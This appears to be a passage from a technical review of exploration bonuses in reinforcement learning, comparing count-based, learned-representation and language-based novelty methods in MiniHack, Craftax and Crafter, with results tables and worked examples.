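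### The reduced action set

MiniHack normally gives the agent 78 actions in the skill tasks. For all seven tasks, Henaff and colleagues reduced these to movement and the few other actions needed, such as picking up, drinking, wearing and zapping. With the full set, none of their methods solved the tasks, including message counting and E3B, their episodic bonus, which measures novelty in learned features.

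Many of the extra actions achieve nothing but still print a message. Trying to pay when there is no shopkeeper prints one, and fighting when nobody is near prints "You attack thin air." The message-counting agent learned to go through many such actions and collect a bonus for each new message without changing the state of the game. E3B agents did something similar. Henaff and colleagues suspect that E3B's features retain the messages because E3B learns those features by predicting the agent's actions, and a message helps identify the action that produced it.

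Message counting therefore rewards its own form of low-level exploration, in which an agent can collect bonuses by trying every command once instead of by walking around. The successes on the skill tasks depended on people who knew the tasks and removed the distracting commands first. But the reduced command set doesn't explain why message counting did better than position and image counting, which failed even with the same set.

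### What episodes have in common

A year later, Henaff and colleagues varied both what the bonus counted and whether the counts carried over between episodes. The earlier table showed that, with position counts in MultiRoom, only the global bonus fails as the number of maps grows. Two other versions of the task showed the same pattern. When the agent had to kick down locked doors, its score with the global bonus fell from 0.72 on one map to −0.23 on new maps, while its score with the episodic bonus fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. When there were monsters in the rooms, the score with the global bonus fell from 0.99 to 0.00, while the score with the episodic bonus stayed at about 0.75.

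When the bonus counts messages instead of coordinates, the global version also works on new maps. The table includes KeyRoom, the key-and-door task that neither kind of bonus solved when counting coordinates. The last column is for the product of the two bonuses.

| Task | Maps | Counted | Global | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | New every episode | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
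| MultiRoom | New every episode | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| KeyRoom | New every episode | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Corridors | One | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Henaff and colleagues explain these results by how much structure the episodes share. For each thing the bonus can count, such as a square or a message, they define a value:

V(z) = the lowest V*(s) among all states s with ψ(s) = z

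Here V*(s) is the return the best possible policy would earn from state s on that episode's map. In MultiRoom with positions, V* is highest at the goal and falls with distance from it. The goal's location changes from map to map, so the valuable squares change too. In KeyRoom with messages, the same messages are valuable on every map. Messages that can only appear once the door is open have the highest value, followed by messages about the key, and messages about walls are near the bottom.

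If the same squares or messages are valuable on every map, an agent with a global bonus eventually reaches them and finds the task's reward. If the valuable ones change from map to map, the agent may have used up the bonus for a square long before the goal appears there. An episodic bonus works wherever the goal is, as long as the episode is long enough for the agent to cover everything.

Henaff and colleagues measured shared structure by computing the cosine similarity of V between randomly chosen pairs of episodes. Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns have the same shape and 0 when they don't overlap. It averaged 0.99 for KeyRoom messages, 0.95 for MultiRoom messages and 0.20 for MultiRoom positions. With position counts, the average fell from 0.465 on 3 maps to 0.358 on 5 and 0.278 on 10, and the global bonus's scores fell too.

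The figures for 3, 5 and 10 maps add less support than they seem to. If there are n maps, two random episodes share a map with probability 1/n, and otherwise their similarity averages 0.198, the unrounded figure for new maps. The overall average should then be

1/n + 0.198·(1 − 1/n)

which gives exactly the three reported values. For a fixed feature, then, the measure only restates the number of maps. The two MultiRoom rows in the table are better evidence, because there the task stays the same, only the counted feature changes, and the global bonus goes from 0.00 to 0.99.

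The account is also hard to use in advance. Calculating V takes the value of the best policy, which is what the agent is still trying to find. Henaff and colleagues therefore looked for a bonus that works in both situations, and multiplied the two:

b = 1[Nₑ(ψ(s)) = 1] / √N(ψ(s))

In every row of the table, the product is at most 0.05 below the better of the two bonuses. Across 16 MiniHack tasks, again with the reduced action set, multiplying E3B by a global bonus from RND or NovelD also improved on E3B alone, whereas adding the two gave no meaningful improvement. This is probably because a global bonus shrinks throughout training. In a sum, the episodic term soon becomes much larger than the global one, but in a product the global term still affects which states get larger bonuses. However, the product did worse than the episodic bonus alone in simulated houses, where the researchers measured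 how much of the building an agent saw.

### Craftax, where the bonuses did not help

Each MiniHack task is short and tests one or two abilities, whereas Craftax requires the agent to learn many skills that build on one another. Matthews and colleagues trained agents in Craftax for a billion steps, with ten runs per method. They compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with versions that added RND, E3B, or the forward-prediction bonus of Pathak and colleagues. None of the bonuses raised the reward, and E3B lowered it significantly. Giving the PPO agent a memory did raise it.

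Matthews and colleagues suggest that Craftax already gives rewards often enough for an agent to learn without a bonus, and that the bonus may only distract it. Achievements earn from 1 point for basic ones, such as collecting wood, to 8 points for the hardest, and the agent also gains or loses 0.1 points of reward for every point of health it gains or loses. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about sparse rewards, and the reward-free experiments in the next section provide more direct evidence.

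Matthews and colleagues made harder achievements worth more points to get agents to explore the dungeon. In early tests, every achievement was worth 1 point, and agents learned to stay out of the dungeon because they usually died quickly there.

Dense rewards explain the bonuses' failure to help better in the early game than in the later one. All the methods learned to make a wooden pickaxe and often entered the dungeon, but agents almost never reached the second underground floor, and none made progress on the two hardest groups of achievements. For an agent that never collects those later rewards, the task is effectively a sparse-reward one, where a bonus should help, but the bonuses didn't. Exploration may not be the only obstacle, since even the agent with memory barely improved when it trained for ten billion steps.

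E3B did change what the agents learned. Agents trained with it were the best at eating a plant, which is perhaps the hardest achievement in the original Crafter because the agent has to plant a sapling and come back when it is ripe. The PPO agent with memory ignored this achievement. But eating a plant is worth only 1 of a possible 226 points in Craftax, so it hardly affected the E3B agents' score.

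The tuning also leaves some doubt. Matthews and colleagues tried three weights for each bonus. For RND and the forward-prediction bonus, they chose the largest of the three, so an even larger one might have done better. E3B scored lower than PPO, which is the same as E3B with a weight of zero, so the weight chosen for E3B was too high for this game.

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reports another Craftax comparison, with and without an entropy bonus. An entropy bonus rewards the agent for varying its actions, whether or not they lead to new states. The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward after a billion steps, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

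| Method | No entropy bonus | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.31 (1.00) | 11.66 (0.33) |
| PPO with RND | 9.62 (1.54) | 11.68 (0.30) |

RND's novelty reward made no clear difference in this game, adding 0.31 percentage points without the entropy bonus and 0.02 with it, both much less than the variation between runs. The entropy bonus, which makes the choice of actions more random, added more than two points with or without RND. Nishimori and colleagues used the official Craftax settings, so the doubt about RND's weight applies here too.

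Their own method scored 11.87% without any bonus. It judges a policy by the best result of several tries instead of the average result of one. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the left lever is the right choice with probability 0.75. With one try, the agent should always pull the left lever, for an average of 0.75. With two tries and credit only for the better one, it should choose at random each time, pulling the left lever with probability 0.75, which raises the average to 0.81. Pulling the same lever twice gains nothing over pulling it once, so the method encourages varied behaviour without a separate reward for it. Nishimori and colleagues say that in their experiments the agents' behaviour looked more like this kind of random variation than like a planned search for information.

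### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

People can explore a game without being given any reward, so they offer another comparison. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play a slightly simplified Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players learned the controls but were not given a goal or shown a score.

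The researchers also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps, with 13 runs of each. One kind received the NovelD bonus, another received APT, a bonus for visiting a wide spread of states, and the third received a reward for achievements and for staying healthy. Five scores measured how well people and agents explored:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean achievement | Share of achievements unlocked in an average episode |
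| Map coverage | Share of the map visited in an average episode |
| Overall achievement | Share of achievements unlocked at least once in all episodes |
| Breadth | Share unlocked level by level, up to the first incomplete level of the achievement tree |
| Depth | How far down the tree the deepest unlocked achievement lies |

On average, adults scored higher than the agents with exploration bonuses (NovelD and APT) on all five measures, including map coverage, and higher than the children on all except breadth. The agents trained on achievements beat the NovelD and APT agents on most scores and did about as well as the adults on mean achievement. The agents also needed over 100 times as many steps as the people to reach similar performance. At about five steps per second, 20 minutes of play is only 6,000 steps.

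Several differences, including prior knowledge, affect the comparison between people and agents. Many of the people had played Minecraft, which resembles Crafter (77% of the children and 54% of the adults), while an agent starts without knowing that trees give wood or that skeletons are dangerous. The comparison among the agents is cleaner because they had the same learning algorithm, inputs and amount of training. It shows that this algorithm could learn more of the game's skills than it did with the two bonuses. However, the achievement reward had an advantage because it was close to what the scores measured.

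Results from the original Crafter benchmark support the same conclusion. An RND agent trained without the game's reward scored 2.0%, while a PPO agent trained with it scored 4.6%, according to the results as reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms.

Lidayan and colleagues then looked for objectives that might describe how people explore. They defined a state by what the player was facing, what was in the inventory and whether health, food, water or energy had just gone up. They left out the player's position and ignored movement, and calculated three quantities from the rest.

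Entropy is −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s, and it is high when a player spreads their time over many different states. Information gain measures how new the player's combinations of state and action are, and it falls as the player repeats them. Empowerment measures control over what happens next:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

where I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, and p(a) is a way of choosing actions. If every action in a state has the same result, empowerment is 0. If the player can reliably choose among four different results, it is log 4, or two bits. The total for a player is the sum over states, based on what that player had experienced.

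Among both adults and children, players with higher entropy and empowerment tended to unlock more achievements. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that players can gain a lot of information by trying every action in every state, even though most of these actions do nothing. The MiniHack agents used a similar shortcut when they collected empty messages.

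Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues therefore propose rewarding variety (entropy) early in training and control (empowerment) later. The evidence is correlational and comes from a small sample, and the agents' results don't fit the proposal neatly. NovelD agents had about as much entropy and empowerment as the agents trained on achievements, yet did worse on most exploration scores. APT agents, whose bonus rewards entropy, had less entropy than the other trained agents. APT calculates entropy from a different description of the state, so this may be another case of a bonus rewarding the wrong kind of variety.

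Some players also talked to themselves. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who more often stated goals, such as getting meat or reaching a tree, unlocked more achievements per episode (correlation 0.8). The adults showed no such pattern. Lidayan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and say it needs a larger study.

### Separating the causes

The 2022 MiniHack comparison is better than the other studies at isolating the effect of what the bonus counts, because the learning algorithm and the tasks stayed the same. The division between navigation and skill tasks is less clear. Kicking down a door is a skill of sorts, and counting positions worked well in the locked version of MultiRoom, where each broken door leads to new squares, but failed in Freeze, where using the wand leads to none. KeyRoom lies between the two, since the key opens up a new room, but only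 a small one, and only after several steps that earn no position bonus. The results therefore support only the claim that position bonuses fail to teach skills that don't soon give the agent somewhere new to go.

The MiniHack tasks also tie skills to text. NetHack's developers wrote its messages to inform human players, so the steps of a useful skill tend to produce distinct messages. Counting messages might help much less in a game with less informative text, or in a robot's environment with no text. The effect of a bonus is hard to isolate in Craftax because of frequent rewards and the limits of the learning algorithm, and in the human comparison because of prior knowledge. A clearer test would use a bonus that counts events instead of places in a large game with a sparse reward and the full set of actions, but none of these studies ran one.

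## Novelty measured in learned representations

In the MiniHack comparison, counting positions worked on one group of tasks and counting messages worked on the other, so choosing what to count required knowing the task. The agent can instead learn what to count. A neural network called the encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the bonus depends on how much that list differs from earlier ones.

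A sparse reward gives the encoder almost nothing to learn from, so researchers train it on information available at every step, such as which action the agent took or how many steps separate two states.

### Counting grids and counting images

In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) tested how much a bonus depends on the form of the observations. They trained agents in four kinds of MiniGrid environment for 40 million frames, with five runs per method. The agents received either a compact code for each tile in their partial view of the grid or a colour image. The count-based bonus was the usual 1/√N. For images, the algorithm first hashed features into short strings of signs, as Tang and colleagues had done.

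With tile codes, counting reached the highest return in the fewest frames in every environment. It even solved a large DoorKey task, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. PPO without a bonus struggled on that task. With images, counting did poorly in most environments. Kayal and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant pixel detail, which the hash cannot separate from the objects that matter.

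Learned features did not automatically fix this problem. The forward-prediction bonus of Pathak and colleagues, which uses features learned by predicting actions, performed almost as well as counting with tile codes but also did poorly with images. The performance of an entropy bonus, which needs no measure of how similar two states are, declined less, and it slightly outperformed counting on two image tasks.

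The study also included DIAYN, which rewards an agent for behaving in ways that a classifier can tell apart using the states it visits. With tile codes, DIAYN agents covered the most positions and observations in three of the four environments, yet they generally had the lowest returns. High coverage can therefore go with poor performance, although these agents also had less time to learn the task because they spent the first 25 million frames without its reward.

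### Features of what the agent controls

E3B, short for Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses, was the method that Henaff and colleagues proposed in 2022 to replace hand-chosen features. Its encoder φ learns by inverse dynamics, the training that Pathak and colleagues used, in which a second network predicts the action a from the features of two consecutive observations. Training minimises

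−log p(a | φ(s), φ(s′))

which is small when the network gives the actual action a high probability. In the example house, recognising that the agent has just turned the stove knob requires some trace of the stove's condition before and after.

E3B then compares each new state with all earlier states of the current episode:

b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + κI

The sum runs over the earlier states, I is the identity matrix, and κ is a small constant (0.1 in the MiniHack experiments) that makes C invertible. C measures how much the episode's features have already varied in each direction. If we picture an ellipse around the features collected so far, a state well outside it earns a large bonus, and one inside it earns little.

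The formula is a generalisation of counting, as a case with two states shows. Let state A have the features (1, 0) and state B the features (0, 1). After three visits to A and one to B, C is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 + κ and 1 + κ. The bonuses for the next visit are

b(A) = 1/(3 + κ) ≈ 0.32 and b(B) = 1/(1 + κ) ≈ 0.91

Without κ, these would be 1/3 and 1, or 1/N for each state. The same holds for any number of states, as long as each has a one-hot code, a list with a 1 in that state's own position and zeros elsewhere.

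E3B's formula also gives a smaller bonus to a new state that resembles earlier ones, whereas a table of counts would treat it as completely new. Suppose the agent now reaches a third state with features (0.8, 0.6), which resembles both A and B. Its bonus is 0.8²/3.1 + 0.6²/1.1, or about 0.53. A completely new one-hot state would earn 1/κ, which is 10.

Inverting C from scratch at every step would be slow, because the work grows with the cube of the number of features, typically between 256 and 1,024 in these experiments. But each step adds only one product, φφᵀ, to C, so the algorithm can update the inverse directly:

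1. Compute u = C⁻¹φ for the new state.
2. Pay the bonus b = φᵀu.
3. Replace C⁻¹ with C⁻¹ − uuᵀ/(1 + b).

At the start of an episode, C⁻¹ is I/κ, so both diagonal entries are 10. The first visit to A gives u = (10, 0) and b = 10. The entry for A falls to 10 − 100/11 = 1/(1 + κ) ≈ 0.91, while the entry for B stays at 10. When the episode ends, C⁻¹ resets to I/κ. Computation now grows only with the square of the number of features, and the calculation ran about three times as fast.

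### How E3B performed

On the 16 MiniHack tasks, E3B had the best overall results by a clear margin on all three of Henaff and colleagues' summary measures. It received complete observations, including the step counter, and roughly matched the best version of NovelD on both the navigation and the skill tasks. So one learned representation could replace two hand-chosen ones, at least with the reduced action set.

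The researchers also changed E3B in three ways to find out which parts mattered:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Random encoder | φ is a random network that never learns |
| Policy encoder | φ shares its weights with the network that chooses actions |
| Non-episodic | C accumulates over all of training instead of one episode |

All three did significantly worse. The first two may have done so because a random encoder cannot filter out things like the step counter, and a policy network has little to learn from before the first reward. The third result is consistent with the finding that global bonuses often fail when every episode has a new map.

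E3B also worked with images. It solved both sparse-reward versions of a three-dimensional maze with a fixed layout, as did RIDE and the forward-prediction bonus. In photorealistic simulations of houses, agents trained without task reward and then explored houses they had never seen. E3B agents revealed more of the floor area than RND, NovelD or forward-prediction agents, although this again measures only coverage.

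### Rewarding change

RIDE also learns features by predicting actions, but compares each state mainly with the one just before it:

b = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √Nₑ(s′)

As before, Nₑ counts visits in the current episode. An action gets no bonus if it changes nothing the encoder registers, however rare the action is. The numerator doesn't shrink just because the agent has made the same change in many earlier episodes, so the agent still receives a bonus late in training. Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that RIDE outperformed count-based bonuses, RND and forward prediction in procedurally generated environments with sparse rewards.

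The size of a change is only a rough guide to its importance. Opening ten similar doors can earn as much reward as making ten different kinds of change. Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggested rewarding a greater variety of changes and considering the longer-term effects of actions. They also thought different kinds of change might correspond to separate skills, which a higher-level controller could combine.

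### A map of the dynamics

In *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration*, Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020) trained an encoder together with a model that predicts the next representation, the reward and whether the episode ends. Prediction alone could lead the encoder to give every state the same representation, because the next one would then be easy to predict. The training objective therefore also includes a term that spreads states apart and another that limits the distance between consecutive states. In the resulting low-dimensional space, states with similar dynamics are close together.

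The novelty of a point x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours among all the states the agent has visited:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − xᵢ‖

The agent uses its model to plan up to five steps ahead towards novel points. In an open grid of 361 squares, it reached 80% of the squares in about 500 steps and all of them in about 800.

A harder maze contained a key that opened a passage to the goal. The researchers also used Acrobot, a control task in which the agent must swing a two-part pendulum above a line. The agents did not receive the task's reward. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal over five runs.

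| Method | Maze with key | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty in the learned map | 525 | 576 |
| Counts of hashed states | 659 | 1,007 |
| RND | 938 | 954 |
| Prediction error | 1,018 | 933 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 1,669 | 593 |
| Random reward | 1,863 | 1,713 |

Bootstrapped DQN explores by training several estimates of future reward and following one at a time. The new method had the lowest average in both tasks, but its lead over hashed counts in the maze and over bootstrapped DQN in Acrobot could easily be due to chance.

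Tao and colleagues plotted the learned map of the maze and found two copies of the floor plan, one for states with the key and one for states without it. Picking up the key therefore took the agent to a new part of the map, where familiar corridors counted as novel again. In the house, turning on the stove had the same effect for an agent that counted joint states. The effect helps in this maze because the key opens the way to the goal.

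Tao and colleagues warn that a very compact representation can lose information the agent needs to explore everything. In a grid with four rooms, the model sometimes treated the passages between rooms as walls, so the agent didn't try them at first and had to find them through random moves. Tao and colleagues also chose the number of dimensions for each environment by hand, as the smallest that could represent how the environment works, so the method still depended on some knowledge of the task.

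### Distance in time

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, object that features learned by predicting actions don't give meaningful distances. They trained an encoder this way on 100 short trajectories through a spiral maze and measured the distance from one square to all the others. The distances should have grown steadily along the spiral, but they didn't. A classifier that estimated whether two squares were within a few steps of each other worked for nearby squares but could not tell most of the more distant ones apart.

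Their method, ETD, learns how long it takes to get from one state to another. If H is the number of steps the agent takes to first reach y from x, behaving as it currently does, the distance is

d(x, y) = −log E[γᴴ]

where E is an average over possible journeys and γ is a discount, such as 0.99. A state that is always ten steps away is at distance 0.10, and one that is always a hundred steps away is at distance 1.0. The bonus for a state is its distance from the nearest earlier state in the episode:

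b(s) = min over earlier states sᵢ of d(sᵢ, s)

Returning to exactly the same state therefore earns zero.

ETD learns the distance by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell real pairs of states from mismatched ones. A real pair is a state x and a later state y from the same episode, with short gaps more likely than long ones. A mismatched pair combines states from different real pairs. The network scores each pair as c(y) − d(x, y), where c adjusts for how common y is overall. After training, the algorithm keeps only d. The network's structure ensures that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but allows the distance from x to y to differ from the distance from y to x.

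Because the distance depends on the agent's behaviour, this bonus can favour skills over walking. Suppose an agent at the stove turns the knob with 1% probability at each step and otherwise does nothing. With γ at 0.99, the state with the stove on is at distance 0.70. A neighbouring square that the agent enters with 25% probability at each step is at distance 0.04, so turning the knob earns a much larger bonus than moving to that square. Once the agent turns the knob half the time, the distance falls to 0.02, so the bonus fades as the action becomes routine.

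In MiniGrid, ETD did better than seven other bonuses across eight difficult tasks, with five runs each. In the hardest task, a maze where keys are hidden in boxes and balls block the doors, ETD came close to the best possible score within 20 million steps, about half as many as NovelD needed. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the observations, NovelD failed completely because no state ever recurred exactly. E3B did reasonably well, and ETD did best.

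One experiment isolated the effect of the distance d by replacing it with ordinary distance in action-prediction features and keeping the rest of ETD's formula. This made little difference in DoorKey but lowered performance in a version of the obstructed maze, which has more objects and steps. In all these tasks, though, opening a door also gives the agent somewhere new to go.

### Looking forward instead of back

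ETD rewards states that were hard to reach from the agent's recent past. C-TeC, a method from Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, rewards actions whose consequences are hard to predict. It also learns from real and mismatched pairs, but here a pair consists of a state and action (s, a) and a later state s_f. One encoder, φ, represents the state and action, and another, ψ, represents the later state. Training brings the two representations of a real pair together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The reward is the remaining distance:

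r = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖

If the encoders were perfect, the average reward for an action would be, up to a scaling factor,

H[S_f | s, a] + E[log p(s_f)]

The first term is the entropy of future states, which is high when the action could lead to many different states. The second is higher when those states are common in the agent's past experience. Together, they favour actions that could lead to many familiar states. RND's bonus tends to fall to zero once the agent has been everywhere, but this one doesn't necessarily do so.

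This theory explains only part of the method's success. When Mohamed and colleagues replaced the two encoders with a single network that scored each pair directly, exploration became much worse, even though that network could in principle learn the same quantity. The errors and limits of the learned representation evidently contribute to the useful novelty signal.

Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the original Crafter, provided the most direct test of skills. The researchers trained agents using PPO with memory for a billion steps, with no reward from the game, then summed their success rates across all achievements. C-TeC scored higher than RND, E3B, the forward-prediction bonus and random play. Removing the game's rewards avoids the problem with the earlier Craftax results, where frequent rewards might have made any bonus unnecessary. The total measures what agents learned to do rather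 than how far they travelled, but agents can raise it through easy achievements as well as hard ones.

C-TeC also did much better than ETD in Crafter when neither received the game's reward. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that looking ahead helps an agent recognise states with long-term value for exploration. Their settings make this explanation doubtful for Craftax-Classic, where the discount for choosing later states was 0.3, which puts over 90% of the weight on states at most two steps ahead. C-TeC's advantage in that game must therefore come mainly from short-term consequences. They also compared several distance functions for C-TeC and used the one that did best in the game, which may have widened its lead over the other bonuses.

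In tests with simulated robots, C-TeC visited more distinct positions than RND, forward prediction and APT. With C-TeC, a humanoid learned to jump over the wall of a U-shaped maze, which no other method discovered. C-TeC did better than ETD with the humanoid, about as well with a four-legged robot in a maze, and worse with a robot arm that had to move a cube.

### Controllable, distant and still irrelevant

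Learning a representation removes some of the guesswork about what to count, but a representation based on what the agent can control, or on how far apart states are in time, doesn't necessarily capture what is relevant to the task. For example, training an encoder to predict actions does not favour a stove over a hallway lamp if the agent can control both equally well, even when the task is to make an omelet.

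This weakness is probably why E3B agents collected empty messages when they had MiniHack's full set of actions. Better training on the same objective might not help, since the objective rewards the encoder for retaining messages that help identify actions.

An encoder trained to predict actions can also miss changes that matter. An agent may just wait while an egg cooks, and the egg's changing appearance reveals little about which action the agent took, so the encoder can predict the action without representing that change. Representations of time are better suited to such slow effects, because a cooked egg always comes many steps after a raw one.

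But bonuses based on temporal distance can reward delay as if it were progress. Mohamed and colleagues built a small example with two branches. On one, the agent moves forward at every step, while on the other it has only a 10% chance of doing so, whatever it does. An agent that maximised ETD's reward chose the slow branch because, with γ at 0.99, the distance formula gives about 0.10 for each new place there, compared with 0.01 on the fast branch. The bonus does not distinguish turning a rarely turned knob, which is a skill, from waiting for a lucky move, which is not. An agent that maximised C-TeC's reward chose the fast branch, but the example has no task, so neither choice is right or wrong.

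C-TeC's result in Craftax-Classic is the best evidence that a learned representation can help an agent learn skills without task reward. But the game suits this approach, because many of its achievements, such as making a pickaxe, give the agent new things to do. A harder test would be a useful step that gives the agent few new things to do, such as cracking the egg.

People who know which features matter can still specify them. In some robot experiments, Mohamed and colleagues restricted the later states to selected parts of the observation. They kept the position of the robot's torso for the mazes and only the position of the cube for the arm.

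## Novelty measured in language descriptions

People mostly describe what is important to them, so text can indicate which features matter without anyone choosing them for each task. NetHack prints a message when a door crashes open or a wand turns to dust, but not when the player steps from one empty square to the next. Mu and colleagues tested whether bonuses based on such descriptions could improve on two strong exploration methods that don't use language.

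### One sentence for many states

An annotator is a function L that takes a state s and outputs a text description, ℓ = L(s). It may output nothing for some states and several descriptions for others. For example, when an agent opens a red door in MiniGrid, both "open the door" and "open the red door" apply.

In the example house, "the stove is on" describes 400 of the 800 joint states. In a house with ten times as many squares, it would describe 4,000 of 8,000, but it would still be one description. The number of states grows with the size of the house, while the number of descriptions depends on what the house contains. Unlike a bonus on joint states, a bonus for new descriptions therefore doesn't reward the agent again for every square it crosses while the stove is on.

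Mu and colleagues used MiniHack's built-in messages as annotations, and for MiniGrid they used BabyAI, a companion platform whose grammar can produce 652 messages about going to, opening, picking up and placing objects. The BabyAI annotator outputs a message when the agent completes the action it describes. The messages in both games are always true, but they aren't selected for relevance to the task. Only 6 to 12 of the 652 BabyAI messages, or 1–2%, are needed for a given MiniGrid task. Agents that solve Wand of Death in MiniHack see about 60 different messages and need 5 to 10 of them. The rest are replies like "That is a silly thing to zap" or reports of events like picking up stones.

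Because so many messages are useless, rewarding all of them equally doesn't work. When Mu and colleagues tried a fixed reward for every message, the agents collected rewards for the easiest ones, such as those for bumping into the nearest wall or walking to the nearest door. They did worse than agents with no bonus. Mu and colleagues proposed two methods that avoid this. L-NovelD gives smaller rewards for familiar messages, and L-AMIGo favours messages that take some effort to reach.

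### L-NovelD

L-NovelD keeps the ordinary NovelD bonus for states and adds a copy of it for descriptions:

b = NovelD(s, s′) + λₗ · max[n(ℓ′) − α·n(ℓ), 0] · 1[Nₑ(ℓ′) = 1]

Here ℓ and ℓ′ are the descriptions of the old and new states, and λₗ is the weight of the language term. The novelty n(ℓ) comes from a separate RND network that takes only text as input. Nₑ now counts descriptions instead of visits to a position. An agent that picks up a wand in a room it has crossed thousands of times gets almost no bonus from the state term but can still get a large one from the language term.

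The state term helps the agent reach places where messages appear. When Mu and colleagues removed it, performance fell in both MiniGrid and MiniHack, even though the language term still faded with repetition. They also tried feeding the state and the text into a single novelty network. This worked well in MiniGrid, where the best weights for the two separate terms were equal, but less well in MiniHack, where the language term needed 50 times the weight of the state term in most tasks. They found these weights by searching, so the method still needs some tuning to the environment.

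### L-AMIGo

The other method builds on AMIGo, which Andres Campero and colleagues published in 2021. AMIGo trains two networks, a teacher that proposes goals and a student that tries to reach them. In the original version, each goal is a pair of coordinates, so the student practises getting to places. L-AMIGo replaces the coordinates with descriptions:

1. The teacher chooses a goal from the descriptions the student has come across so far.
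2. The student receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a state with exactly that description.
3. The teacher receives 0.7 if the student needed at least t* steps, and −0.3 if the student finished sooner or never finished.
4. When the student has completed ten goals in a row at the current threshold, t* rises by 1.

The teacher therefore does best by proposing goals that are difficult but possible for the student, and these get harder as the student improves. The teacher also receives extrinsic reward whenever the student earns it, which favours goals that lead towards the task. In MiniGrid, the difficulty threshold t* started at 7 steps and could rise to 100. In MiniHack, it could rise only from 1 to 2, because Mu and colleagues found high difficulty less important there. The rising threshold therefore can't explain much of the method's success in MiniHack.

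Language goals create a problem that coordinates mostly avoid, since "go to the red door" is impossible on a map without a red door. L-AMIGo's teacher therefore multiplies two estimates:

p(ℓ | s) ∝ p_ground(ℓ | s) · p_policy(ℓ | s)

The policy network estimates which goals are worth proposing, and the grounding network estimates which are achievable from the starting state. Suppose the policy network gives the red door 0.5 and opening a box 0.2, while the grounding network gives them 0.02 and 0.9. Multiplying the two networks' estimates gives 0.01 for the door and 0.18 for the box, so the teacher proposes opening the box 18 times as often. The grounding network learns by predicting, from each episode's starting state, the first description the student will encounter.

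Without the grounding network, L-AMIGo did just as well in MiniHack, but in MiniGrid it did somewhat worse and its results varied more between runs. Mu and colleagues suggest this is because door colours change between MiniGrid episodes, whereas every Wand of Death episode has a wand and a minotaur.

The teacher's goals show what the student is practising. In a MiniGrid task with a ball in a locked room, the teacher first proposed opening any door, then opening doors of particular colours, then picking up the key, and finally picking up the ball. Its goals in Wand of Death progressed less directly. It proposed finding staircases and slings, and for a while throwing stones at the minotaur, which doesn't work, before it proposed goals involving the wand.

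### Results on 13 tasks

Mu and colleagues trained each method five times on six MiniGrid and seven MiniHack tasks. The table shows the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of the extrinsic reward for some of these tasks and for all 13 together. KeyCorridor is the task with the ball in a locked room. In River, the agent has to push boulders into the water to make a bridge.

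| Task | AMIGo | L-AMIGo | NovelD | L-NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridor, small | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| KeyCorridor, medium | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| KeyCorridor, large | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| River | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Wand of Death, medium | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Wand of Death, hard | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Four rooms with lava, monsters and locked doors | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
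| All 13 tasks | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Language raised AMIGo's overall score by 0.27, or 47%, and NovelD's by 0.35, or 85%. Both gains were statistically significant, although results on individual tasks often varied widely between runs.

Mu and colleagues report that the gains tend to be larger in larger environments, which have more states but about the same number of messages. NovelD fits this pattern. It solved the small KeyCorridor and failed on the large one, while L-NovelD did almost equally well on both. AMIGo does not fit the pattern in KeyCorridor, where it solved the large version without language, but it does in Wand of Death. In the medium version, where the minotaur is asleep in a narrow corridor, plain AMIGo did better. Both versions of AMIGo scored 1.00, but L-AMIGo's confidence interval extends down to 0.82. In the hard version, where the minotaur is awake and chases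 the agent around a larger room, plain AMIGo learned nothing.

Part of the gain came from information that the plain methods lacked. In MiniHack every agent could read the messages, whether or not its bonus used them, but in MiniGrid the plain AMIGo and NovelD agents could not. When Mu and colleagues added the messages to every MiniGrid agent's observations, the overall advantage of the language methods fell by 30–40%, to 0.16 for AMIGo and 0.24 for NovelD, but remained significant. NovelD still failed on the large KeyCorridor, scoring 0.01 compared with 0.89 for L-NovelD.

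### Grouping states and understanding words

A network can use messages to learn which states belong together, and can use their wording to learn how the messages relate to each other. Mu and colleagues separated these effects by replacing each message with an arbitrary identifier, so "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. The identifiers group the states exactly as the messages do but don't show that both messages are about doors.

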